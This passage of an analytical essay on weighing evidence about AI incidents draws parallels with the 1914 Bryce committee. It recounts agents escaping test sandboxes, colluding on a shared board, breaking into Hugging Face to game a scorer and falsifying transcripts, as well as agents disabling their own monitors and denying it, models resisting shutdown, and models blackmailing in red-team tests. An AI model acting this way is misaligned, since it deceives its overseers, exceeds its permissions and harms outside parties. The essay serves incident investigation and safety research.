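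The committee could not easily have worked out from records who had met whom. Britain had no official register of the refugees until early December 1914, and clerks who struggled with Belgian names entered many people twice. But the examiners interviewed the witnesses in person, and could have asked them where they had stayed and whether they had heard of similar cases.

The committee therefore had no good reason to think a common source was very unlikely, yet its claim that the force of the evidence was "cumulative" depended on that. None of this proves that any particular witness repeated a rumour.

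### How sifting made the witnesses agree

The committee increased the agreement among its witnesses by leaving out stories that had little support from others. It then cited that agreement as a reason to believe the remaining witnesses.

Suppose 100 refugees describe how soldiers behaved in a town, and 60 of them mention a particular cruelty while 40 describe something different. An editor discards 30 of the 40 accounts because no other witness supports them. Agreement rises from 60 percent to 86 percent (60 of the remaining 70 witnesses) without any new evidence about the town.

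Rejecting witnesses who made a bad impression could have had a similar effect. An examiner who had heard the same story many times might have found a witness with a different story less convincing, and noted his doubts. But some of the discarded depositions were presumably more lurid than the ones the committee kept. The committee's selection probably made the evidence look more consistent than it was, but not necessarily more hostile to Germany.

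Witnesses had also partly selected themselves. A refugee from a village where German troops had behaved well had little reason to come forward. His silence mattered to the claim that the outrages were systematic, because the committee had no count of the villages the army had passed through without killing anyone. It would not have cast doubt on the killings in Aarschot, since he wasn't there.

### Different towns and different details

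The committee's defenders can reasonably reply that copying does not easily explain how varied the depositions were. A refugee at Earls Court could hear a tale about severed hands and repeat it, but he would have had more trouble picking up an account as precise as that of the shooting near Herve station, which gave the date and time of day. A single rumour spreading among the refugees would also have produced more repetition and less local detail. People from other towns described other streets and victims, and their dates broadly followed the German advance.

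The agent example shows how much this could matter. Suppose all the witnesses within each town had copied one another, so that each town counted as a single report with a ratio of 5. Five independent towns would still raise the probability that German troops were shooting civilians from 1 percent to 97 percent. With a 20 percent chance that all five towns had one source, it would rise to only 6 percent. The variety of the details is the best reason to think that the real chance of a single source was far lower than 20 percent.

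It supports only the general charge, though, and not single-witness stories such as the one from Haecht.

Variety among reports is good evidence that they weren't copied from each other, but it is much weaker evidence that the witnesses didn't share a bias. The German stories about francs-tireurs came from many towns and differed in their details, yet they were false, because many soldiers had arrived with the same expectation and made similar mistakes separately.

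The two sets of stories differ in how much the witnesses had to infer. A Belgian who watched soldiers line up his neighbours and shoot them could describe what he had seen, but a German soldier who heard a shot in a village had to decide who had fired it, and he had been told what to expect. When several users say that an agent was "trying to escape", a developer should similarly find out what they saw the agent do, because their agreement about the motive may come from having read the same articles about AI.

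### When the sources are AI systems

Agreement among press reports of an AI incident is the easiest kind to discount. If twenty outlets rewrite one company's statement, the developer has only one independent report. An outlet that has interviewed someone new or obtained a document adds a second, even if it copied the rest of its article.

When agents run on the same model, it is harder to tell how many of their reports are independent, because they can make the same mistake without ever communicating. Suppose five agents review a colleague's action and all conclude that the user had authorised it. They had the same training and probably similar instructions, so if one misread the permission, the others are likely to have misread it too. They may also have communicated, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did on a shared message board.

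Human evaluators can have the same problem if they borrow one another's tests. If two laboratories run the same prompts through the same software, a scoring bug can make both report a deception that didn't happen. Physicists faced a similar problem in 2011, when an experiment called OPERA seemed to detect neutrinos travelling faster than light. A second experiment, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam from the CERN laboratory but had its own detector. It could therefore expose a fault in OPERA's detector, but a fault in the beam might have produced the same error in both.

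Developers increasingly use language models as judges to read transcripts and decide whether an agent misbehaved. When several judges agree, their agreement can be weaker evidence than the size of the panel suggests, because their judgments aren't independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten AI judges provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families provided roughly as much evidence as two independent judges, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single member.

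Adding judges helps so little because their errors are correlated. Under a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.2, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than 5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

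Choosing judges from different companies helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. In one dataset, sharing a developer was associated with a rate about 7 percentage points higher, and sharing an architecture with a rate about 8 points higher. This is a reason not to use a model as the only judge of transcripts from its own family. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, so a panel of better models may be right more often without its agreement being more informative.

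These experiments used benchmark and forecasting questions, and judges might be more or less correlated when they read incident transcripts. Also, when models agree with each other but not with the official answer, the official answer may be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question whose answer key listed B while all four models chose D, and notes that flawed questions may explain some of the shared "errors". One of its comparisons had only 12 shared wrong answers, too few to establish much.

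A developer can measure how often the judges on its own panel make the same mistakes by planting transcripts whose correct verdict it already knows. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a suitable measure. It runs each model five times on every question and, among all the pairings in which at least one of two models is wrong, counts how often both give the same wrong answer. If two judges keep clearing guilty agents in the same planted transcripts, their agreement on a new transcript should count as little more than one vote. A person who reads the transcript without seeing the models' verdicts would probably add more evidence than a tenth model.

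### Questions that reveal a common source

A developer can rarely calculate the chance that several reports have one source, but it can ask questions that change its estimate a great deal:

- *When did you first write this down, and what had you already read or heard about it?* A support ticket from before the first news story cannot have copied that story.
- *What did you see before anyone explained it to you?* This separates what the person observed from what they concluded later.
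- *Do the reports make the same mistakes?* Two users may both give the right time because they both saw the event. If both give the same wrong version number, one of them has probably copied the other, or both have read the same post.
- *What can each person add that was not in the public account?* Someone who was there can usually supply a dull detail that no journalist would have printed.
- *Who else could have noticed, and what do they say?* The developer should contact some of the users who did not complain.
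- *Which reports did we discard before counting, and would we have kept them if they had agreed with the rest?*
- *Which model, prompt and test did each evaluator use?*
- *If the claim is false, what single mistake could have produced all of these reports?* The answer might be a wrong server clock, a misleading forum post or a bug in a shared test, and the developer should check it before collecting any more reports.

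## Checking logs, transcripts and models' own accounts

Interviews can only recover what people noticed and remember. When a complaint concerns an AI agent, the developer often has a transcript as well, and the Bryce committee had nothing comparable for most of its stories. For the law firm whose files left its network at 2 a.m., the developer can search the transcript for the command that sent them rather than having to judge whether the firm's staff seem truthful.

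This is a large advantage, but only if somebody kept the record. The agent may also have been able to alter it, and it may be too long for anyone to read.

### What to secure first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime first copy whatever will disappear soonest, even if something more durable would make better evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts this rule to AI systems. It puts the working memory of the chips that run the model first because new requests overwrite it, although investigators can rarely recover it without advance preparation. The context window, which is all the text available to the model at a given moment, usually vanishes with the request unless the developer logs it. Model weights and training data come last because they are unlikely to disappear soon.

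A developer that has just received a report should therefore suspend automatic deletion before it reads anything. It can then copy these records:

| Record | What it can help settle | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, including the chain of thought | What instructions the agent had and which commands it issued | Scheduled deletion, or a crash that wipes recent activity |
| System and network logs outside the agent's reach | Whether the commands ran, and what left the network | Nobody switched logging on |
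| Timestamps | Which event came first | Clocks disagree, or the log gives only the start and end of a run |
| Model version, settings and system prompt | Whether investigators are examining the model that acted | A routine update |
| Tool data, such as web pages and database replies | What information the agent received, and what its actions changed | The page or database changes |
| The victim's logs | What happened on the other organisation's machines | The victim rebuilds its systems before copying them |

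Most of these appear in the recommendations of *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) or *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advice from 23 experts. Both papers explain why a transcript is often not enough. In an example from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, an agent's log consists of browser snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that a log may record only a click on some region of a web page, when the investigator needs to know that the region was the "approve" button. It also calls for a record of whose permissions the agent was using at each step. Without one, an investigator could mistake an agent using an employee's login for the employee.

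The developer should keep logs of whole runs, not just the entries that look suspicious. A series of steps can be harmful even if each looks routine, and an investigator who has only excerpts may miss the harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model whose failures the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added monitoring of its whole course of action before restoring limited use.

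Deciding how long to keep everything is harder. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. OpenAI took about two months to find its model's activity in the Australian Medicare portal, so a 30-day log would have been deleted by then. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for high-risk systems, although lawmakers have postponed those requirements until at least December 2027. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly.

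Transcripts also contain users' private messages, which is a good reason not to keep them all forever. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that the developer can extend when something needs investigating, with longer retention for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend money. This seems a sensible compromise, but it doesn't cover customers who have arranged for the developer to store no data. If one of them reports an incident, their own logs may be the only evidence.

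### How access limits the conclusion

Three investigators can study the same incident and justifiably reach conclusions of different strength. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

The company that built the model has white-box access, meaning the model's weights and training data, and can link the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The financial firm has grey-box access, meaning the prompts, logs and tool records but not the model itself. It can show that a suspicious document in the assistant's database does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that its policy checks ran as configured. This rules out some explanations, but the firm is still only moderately confident about the cause. A regulator with black-box access sees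 only inputs and outputs, and it can no longer test the version that did the harm because the developer has updated the model.

The people harmed by an incident therefore tend to have the worst evidence about its cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for a verifiable, dated link between each piece of behaviour and the exact model version, settings and data that produced it. No such system is in general use, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested their procedure across a range of real investigations. But a developer can at least store a version number with every response and keep a copy of each version it retires.

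Full access does not guarantee an explanation either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. OpenAI ran the agents in closed environments without the safeguards it uses in its products. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began getting past the controls and reaching the internet on 8 July. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

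Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. It later acknowledged that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The terms let OpenAI redact non-public information. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had been leaving one another messages in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

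Many agents had an impossible task, since the test's creators estimate that the specified weakness provides no way into 30 to 40 percent of the target programs. These agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer instead, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and a copy of the message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model. This was closest to grey-box access, although few grey-box investigators get to read a model's unedited reasoning.

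Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts also show the agents losing access then. This match is stronger evidence than a match between two OpenAI records would be, because an error in OpenAI's logging would not have changed what Hugging Face recorded.

### Measuring what was missing

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, followed by about 200 more at their request. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The transcripts were very long, but the investigators did not know what proportion of the activity they covered.

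To check how much of the activity the transcripts covered, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then did the same with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

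OpenAI responded with a much larger set of transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators drew another 100 messages, and this time they found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more, leaving one untraced. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity during the period, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent of that activity.

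The conclusion seems sound, though the sample alone supports "over 95 percent" better than "well over". If exactly 95 percent of messages had come from agents covered by the transcripts, a sample of 100 would have contained at most one untraceable message about 4 percent of the time. The test doesn't cover agents that never posted on the board. METR knew that some agents had communicated elsewhere, for example by sharing files through an outside service, but its searches suggested that this was a small minority of the traffic.

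A test like this could have shown the Bryce committee how little evidence it had from towns such as Tamines. If the committee had a list of missing residents, it could have drawn 100 names and checked how many appeared in its depositions.

A developer can run the same test using a victim's logs. If the law firm's network recorded 200 suspicious transfers, the developer can choose 50 at random and look for each one in the agent's transcripts. If it can't find one, either transcripts are missing or something other than the agent also moved files.

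### Gaps and falsified entries

Even the larger set was incomplete. The agents' virtual computers sometimes reset, which erased the latest part of the transcript. Other transcripts ended too early. Three messages in the sample were dated after their apparent writers' transcripts had ended, by about 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the times of actions from moments when an agent looked up the time, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most of their estimates were quite accurate, but one put an apparent falsification before the message board existed, which they took to be a mistake. Estimates like these can show that one project began a day before another, but they are poor evidence of which of two agents had an idea first.

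The names on the message board also needed checking, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. The investigators were more confident about who had written each message once they could trace it to a transcript.

More worryingly, some agents had learned to falsify their records. At least 96 transcripts, roughly 7 percent, contained entries that did not show what had happened. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the transcript shows a different word. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one.

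As far as anyone can tell, the agents were not trying to fool investigators. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task as intended. Many wanted to change earlier entries, but METR found no case in which one succeeded. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue* (2026) also describes models trying to delete or alter records of what they had done.

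The 7 percent figure is probably too low, because the automated search missed at least one falsification the investigators already knew about, and subtler ones would be harder to find. METR argues that the crude tests it saw are far from tampering that leaves no trace, so it would have expected to find some attempts in between. The argument is reasonable, especially since the agents tended to announce their successes on the board. But the investigators did not search the board thoroughly for such announcements, and they could not exclude subtler falsification.

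There is also some doubt about the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially changed the messages, because it had seen only failed attempts and the agents had little reason to try. A copy from 13 July would have left less doubt.

The investigators' first search for deception missed the falsification, and they did not discover that it had succeeded until their third visit. If they had published after the first two days, readers would probably have assumed that the transcripts were accurate.

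A developer should ask which conclusions depend on entries that an agent could have falsified, rather than discount every transcript by 7 percent. The copy of the board can confirm that an agent posted a message, and Hugging Face's records confirm that someone broke into its systems. A claim that a command produced a certain result deserves more caution because it may depend on the transcript alone.

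The simplest protection is to store records where the agent cannot write to them. During the July attack, agents edited log files in their own working environments, but this did not affect the investigators' transcripts, which came from a separate system. For this reason, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend storing an agent's full context in a tamper-proof form. A developer that hasn't done so can still compare the transcript with network logs, which the agent may not have been able to reach.

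### When AI systems read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Three people couldn't have read 1,300 of them in six days, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents searched the transcripts, sorted the messages and wrote well over a thousand pages of findings, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The human investigators read selected passages and tried to check the most important claims.

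The AI analysts made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were real.

They also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which skewed their judgement. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI analyst review the episode, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

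The approval came from other agents taking part in the attack, so it should have been disregarded. The second opinion was not very independent either, because both analysts ran on the same kind of model. The Bryce committee's examiners had a similar weakness, since they became easier to convince as they heard more stories.

GPT-5.6 Sol had an additional conflict of interest, since about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators saw no sign that their analysts had lied, but were not confident they would have noticed. A model from another company would have been better in principle, but few developers would send their most sensitive transcripts to a competitor.

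METR says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand, and that a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Both claims seem right. A developer in this position should treat an AI analyst's findings as leads and require each claim to cite the exact transcript entry, so that a person can read it in context. Someone should also read a random sample of the passages the analyst considered unimportant, because checking only its findings won't reveal what it missed.

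### When the model is the witness

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not question. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

Losing access to the model mattered less than losing a human witness would have, because a fresh copy would have had no memory of July. To explain why it attacked Hugging Face, it would have had to read the transcripts and interpret them, much as the AI analysts did. The investigators mainly lost the chance to put the model in similar situations and watch what it did. Locking away a model that has just taken part in a break-in is a sensible precaution, provided the developer keeps an intact copy for later tests.

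A running agent may have its earlier actions in its context window, but its account of them can still be false. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases from ordinary coding work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. It had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, so it may have treated the alerts as messages it was supposed to prevent. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not removed it.

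ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also includes the denial, and Zorz's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) covers the same events. All three articles rely on OpenAI's disclosure, so they count as one source. But a company has little reason to invent a story in which its own product disables a safety system and gives a false account of it.

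The reason for the denial is much less certain. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation and had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. An agent that copied some code without noticing that the monitor was missing could have given the programmer the same answer as one that was lying.

The July transcripts contain a clearer example of an agent losing track of its own actions. After a reset wiped its recent memory, one agent found messages on the board that it had written, and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. If someone had asked about the messages before the agent found them, it would probably have sincerely but wrongly denied writing them.

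Models have also persisted in false denials under questioning. Futurism describes tests in which researchers confronted o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, about disabling its oversight mechanism. The model claimed to know nothing about it or blamed a technical error, and it stuck to such denials in 99 percent of cases. If a model that has disabled its monitor denies it 99 percent of the time, and one that has not always denies it, the likelihood ratio for a denial is 0.99, so a denial barely changes the developer's estimate. Newer models may admit such actions more often, but a developer needs to measure that before giving their denials any weight.

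A model's confession isn't conclusive either. Models often give the answer a questioner seems to want, so the Home Office's rule against leading questions applies here. "List every change you made to the monitoring code" is a better prompt than "Did you disable the monitor?" because the answer contains details that an engineer can compare with the code. In the October case, an engineer could check the code to establish whether the monitor was missing, whatever the agent said.

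A model's explanation of how or why it did something is harder to check than its description of what it did. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated the total while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of adding the columns and carrying the one. The total was correct, but this plausible explanation did not match the model's internal workings. An agent's explanation of why it deleted a customer's files could be wrong in the same way, even if its description of the deletion is accurate.

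### Comparing chains of thought with the German diaries

The Bryce committee trusted the German diaries largely because the soldiers had not written them for its benefit. Much of the agents' reasoning during the July attack is appealing as evidence for the same reason. The agents wrote it while deciding what to do, and it often counted against them. One noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server, not Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, giving the reasons "task impossible, peers doing it".

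The agents do not seem to have tailored this reasoning for an audience. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but a search of all the transcripts found no evidence that they planned to disguise their reasoning. One agent's reasoning included a question about whether it was being logged. METR does not know why the agents expected the scorer to ignore their reasoning, but suggests that they may have learned this during training, since OpenAI tries to avoid rewarding or penalising chains of thought.

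The agents' reasoning also suggests why they broke into Hugging Face. An AI analyst classified 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and judged that about 60 percent mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while roughly 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives were often hard to separate. But from the actions alone, investigators would probably have concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tests. OpenAI would then have had the wrong problem to fix, because hiding the answers more securely would not have stopped an agent that was looking for the scorer.

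But a model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause of its decision. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answers into multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to follow a hint, they checked whether the hint appeared in its chain of thought. It did about 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. A soldier could also leave things out of his diary, and the committee could not have known what was missing. A transcript with no sign of a bad motive is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't have one.

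The omissions are probably less serious when a task is complicated. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it usually has to reason in writing to carry out a break-in that takes several days. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models that needed written reasoning to complete a task had trouble hiding their intentions from a monitor without substantial help.

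Later research suggests that models also have trouble controlling how they reason. Blockchain News (2026) describes an OpenAI study, published in March, in which models tried to follow rules about the wording of their chains of thought. GPT-5.2 Thinking used the forbidden word "XOR" four more times after it had recognised its first mistake. This is encouraging for investigators because a model that can't avoid one word will struggle to write a convincing false chain of thought. But the larger models in the study were slightly better at controlling their reasoning, and OpenAI has released several more capable models since.

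The transcripts are also less independent of one another than the diaries, since nearly all of them came from copies of one model that had read the same message board. Each is good evidence of what its agent was doing, but a belief about Hugging Face that appears in the transcripts of 700 agents is little better supported than if it appeared in one agent's.

People can write differently when they expect others to read their words. After May 1915, a German soldier could have learned that the British were printing captured diaries, and might have been more careful about what he wrote in his own. Similarly, future models may learn from accounts of the July attack that investigators read chains of thought, and this might change what they write.

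Developers can cause the same problem more directly. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers penalised models for reasoning about cheating. With enough of this pressure, the models could learn to hide such reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Similarly, if an army had punished soldiers for recording executions in their diaries, a lack of such entries would not have shown that the executions had stopped. Before relying on a chain of thought, an investigator should therefore ask whether the developer ever penalised the model during training for what it wrote there.

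## Repeating a red-team finding under changed conditions

The Bryce committee could not have learned by questioning witnesses whether the soldiers who fired in August 1914 would have done so if nobody had warned them about snipers. A developer can often test this kind of question by giving the same model the same instructions and files, watching what happens over hundreds of runs, and then repeating the runs with one detail changed. This requires access to the model, which investigators did not have after OpenAI locked away the one behind most of the July attack.

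Repetition matters because a model picks its words partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions. One transcript shows that an agent did something once, but not how often it would do so or why.

Suppose a red team reports that a coding agent copied files off a test network without permission. The developer can check the finding in six steps:

1. Obtain the exact prompts and settings, including the model version, the tools and every file the agent could read. A summary such as "we told it not to copy anything" is not enough, because a few words can change the result.
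2. Repeat the run many times.
3. Report the rate with its denominator, and define what counted. "Copied at least one file in 30 of 100 runs" is much more useful than "repeatedly copied files".
4. Change one condition at a time, such as the wording of the ban on copying.
5. Add a control that removes the suspected cause. If the agent copies files just as often without it, the explanation is wrong.
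6. Ask a second team to classify the transcripts without seeing the first team's verdicts.

### The dispute over models resisting shutdown

In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, announced that some models had sabotaged attempts to turn them off. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it received a message that its computer was about to shut down. The model could let this happen or tamper with the shutdown script and finish the problems.

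OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when Palisade did not tell it to allow the shutdown. When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the script, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

Critics objected that Palisade had given the models conflicting orders, since a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish its task. In July Palisade responded by rerunning the test with clearer prompts. Resistance fell, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47 percent of runs when Palisade had told it to allow one even if it had not finished the task.

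Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, mostly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the researchers told Gemini | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and requesting the next problem is the way to comply | 100% |
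| The same, but a newer model will replace it and it will be wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown comes only after it has finished | 100% |

In the last row, the control, Gemini had no task left to protect and accepted the shutdown every time. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a "survival drive".

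The 7 percent in the first row is the share of runs in which Gemini immediately requested the next problem. Google DeepMind counted everything else as a failure to comply, including saving work or looking at the shutdown script, so the other 93 percent of runs were not necessarily sabotage. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so its 79 percent is not directly comparable to DeepMind's 93 percent.

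The third row also combines two changes. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands in a mistaken attempt to accept the shutdown, so they told it how to comply as well as which instruction took priority. Some of the earlier "failures" may have been attempts to obey, and the rise from 84 to 100 percent does not show which clarification had more effect.

An outsider later repeated part of both experiments in a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. With Palisade's prompts, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 percent of Palisade's 1,000 runs. If the true rate were 23.4 percent, 100 runs would produce 15 or fewer cases only about 3 percent of the time, so the setup or the model may have differed slightly. With DeepMind's prompts, the model never resisted. The project is good support for both sets of results,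 but it reused Palisade's code, so any fault in that code would have affected it too.

Palisade later tested thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs when they had no instruction to comply. Telling them to comply cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A clearer instruction lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 percent. The rate fell to 2 percent only when Grok 4 was told that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

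Thorstad, who doubts that we can learn much about catastrophic risk from these experiments, fairly points out that most of the remaining problem came from one of the thirteen models, on one task that could not have harmed anyone. But DeepMind did not report trying its prompts on Grok 4, where they would have been most informative. An operator might also reasonably expect a model to obey an ordinary instruction to allow shutdown, without the extra emphasis.

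A reader of the DeepMind post and one of the researchers also disagreed about what "unclear instructions" had explained. The reader argued that the models had worked out that staying on would help them finish their task, and that clear instructions had merely outweighed this reasoning. The reader expected such reasoning to grow stronger as companies trained models on longer tasks. The researcher replied that the goal of finishing the current task explained all the results without assuming a general drive to survive.

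The control supports the researcher's interpretation, since a model with a strong drive to survive should also have resisted after finishing its work. It can't rule out a weak drive. The researchers acknowledge this and say the test is too sensitive to wording to measure a mild preference.

A developer can act on the finding without settling the argument over its cause. An agent that disables a shutdown script because its orders conflict is still a problem, since people often give conflicting orders. The cause matters more when the developer chooses a remedy. Rewriting the prompt may be enough to fix a misunderstanding, but it would be a weak defence against a model that valued its own survival.

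### What the blackmail experiments established

Anthropic's blackmail result is probably the most widely retold red-team finding of 2025. In the main version, a model instructed to serve American interests handled email for a fictional company. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and would replace it that afternoon with a model that had different goals. Anthropic ran 16 models from several companies 100 times each. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 runs.

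In the control, the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, and no model blackmailed anyone. When they removed only the conflict, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96 to 86 percent, while GPT-4.1's fell from 80 percent to zero. Anyone who had tested only the threat and the conflict together might have assumed that both models were reacting to the threat.

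The researchers had built the scenario to produce blackmail. They repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and closed off the alternatives by implying that the executive would not listen and that the board was out of reach. This is a legitimate way to look for a weakness. But the 96 percent was measured in a situation that the researchers had selected because it went badly, so it is very weak evidence of how often an office email agent would blackmail someone. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

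Those conditions tended to disappear in retellings. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's document on Claude 4, which said that Claude would often attempt blackmail "in these scenarios". The Jerusalem Post later reported misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios", but the figure was 96 percent of runs of a single scenario. A model that resorted to blackmail in 96 out of 100 different situations would be far more dangerous. In a related test of leaking company secrets, Claude Opus 4's rate ranged from 2 to 84 percent depending on the goal the researchers had given it, so results from one scenario don't carry over to others.

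Retellings of the shutdown results had similar problems. Small Wars Journal (2025) described models defying explicit instructions and cited o3's 79 sabotaged runs as a sign of "a dangerous capacity for self-preservation". But o3 had not been instructed to allow the shutdown in those runs, and its motive could not be inferred from the count. The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’* said that "chatbots are refusing to shut down", as if this were happening to customers, though it went on to report doubts about the artificial settings.

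Even a short account of a red-team finding can state the condition under which it was made. Salib (2025), writing for the legal site Lawfare, began with the words "In recent simulations". The PYMNTS headline *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* includes the condition "if cornered". A developer that receives such a finding secondhand should look for a similar phrase, and go back to the original if there isn't one.

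It would also be wrong to dismiss a result because it came from a simulation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) mentions a case from actual use. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting program, rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. The blackmail experiments had given some warning that an agent might try to coerce someone who stood in its way, but they could not have shown that an agent had done so in actual use.

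### The criticism that the evidence was anecdotal

In July 2025 researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, criticised much of this work in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). They compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argued that the ape researchers had relied too heavily on anecdotes, read human traits into their animals and lacked a strong theory, and that AI researchers risked doing the same. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* highlighted the related complaint that many tests had no hypotheses or control conditions.

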